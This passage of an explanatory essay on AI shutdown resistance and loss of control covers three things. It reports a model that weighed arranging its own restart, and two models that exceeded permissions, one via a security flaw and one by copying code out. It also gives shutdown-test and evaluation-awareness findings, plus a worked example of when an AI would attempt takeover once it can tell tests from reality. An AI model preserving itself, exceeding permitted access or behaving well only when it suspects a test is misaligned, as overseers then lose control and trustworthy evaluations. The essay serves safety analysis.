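Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases of unusual behaviour by models it was using internally. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one in which a model working as a researcher's assistant learned from a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea. Instead it saved notes for a handover, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

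By asking, the model got much of what a restart would have given it. This outcome fits either a helpful assistant or an AI that wanted to keep running, since both would want the researcher's work to continue. Even an AI that wanted to keep running would have had good reason to ask openly, because people were willing to help and a secret restart might have lost their trust. A case in which they refused would reveal more about the model's motive.

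Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the behaviour did not amount to misalignment, but that a model that thinks about shutdown and prepares for it could make other incidents more serious. The same report describes two such incidents. One model exploited a security flaw during an evaluation to get into an internal server for chip design. Another copied source code out of a protected environment during training. Neither incident involved survival, but both models went beyond what people had permitted.

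A few disclosed cases can't establish how often this behavior occurs. OpenAI chose them because they were unusual, and the report doesn't give the number of models that learned of a coming shutdown and kept working.

### What a test can reveal about a model's goals

A stable goal should produce similar behaviour however people describe the situation. The shutdown tests are therefore weak evidence that models have a lasting aversion to being switched off, since changing a sentence cut Grok 4's resistance from 67% to 2%, and a signature check cut Fable 5's from 23% to zero. This sensitivity also makes the good results less reassuring, because a model that complies because of how a request is worded may not comply when the wording or task changes.

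Models might also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models read the test transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 95% for SWE-bench Verified and 97% for Terminal-Bench 2. For SWE-chat, which used real developers' sessions, it was 43% before the shutdown request and 79% after it. Genuine transcripts from ordinary use averaged 81%, so the two models rated the SWE-chat tests as no more likely to be evaluations than real use.

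That is progress, but it measures what the judges noticed rather than what the tested models did. More realistic tests also did not consistently produce more resistance. The failure rate on SWE-chat was higher than on one benchmark and lower than on the other, and the three tests also differed in their tasks and software.

The paperclip AI from the beginning shows the danger most clearly. It values control of the world at 100, its ordinary work at 60 and a failed takeover attempt at zero. Suppose it sees an opportunity to take over, and an attempt would succeed 90% of the time if the opportunity is real but never if it is a test. If the AI puts the chance of a test at 50%, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, so it goes on making paperclips. If it becomes better at spotting tests, it still passes the ones it recognises. But when it puts the chance of a test at only 10%, an attempt is worth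 0.9 × 90 = 81, so it tries to take over, even though its goal hasn't changed.

Realistic tests therefore also deter this AI from taking real opportunities, as long as it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above one-third. This protection ends once the AI can tell tests from real opportunities.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. The reviewers rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction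 of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability.

Uuk and colleagues expect some of this weakness to be permanent, because nobody can responsibly give an AI a real chance to escape just to see whether it would. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and they warn that the evidence may always lag behind the newest systems. They also suspect that striking results get more attention than null ones, so the studies they chose probably make the risk look better supported than it is.

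Developers deciding whether a model is safe to use may find it easier to show that it would fail if it tried to take control than that it would never try. A low chance of success is a good reason to expect a weak AI to remain peaceful, but this reason disappears as models improve.
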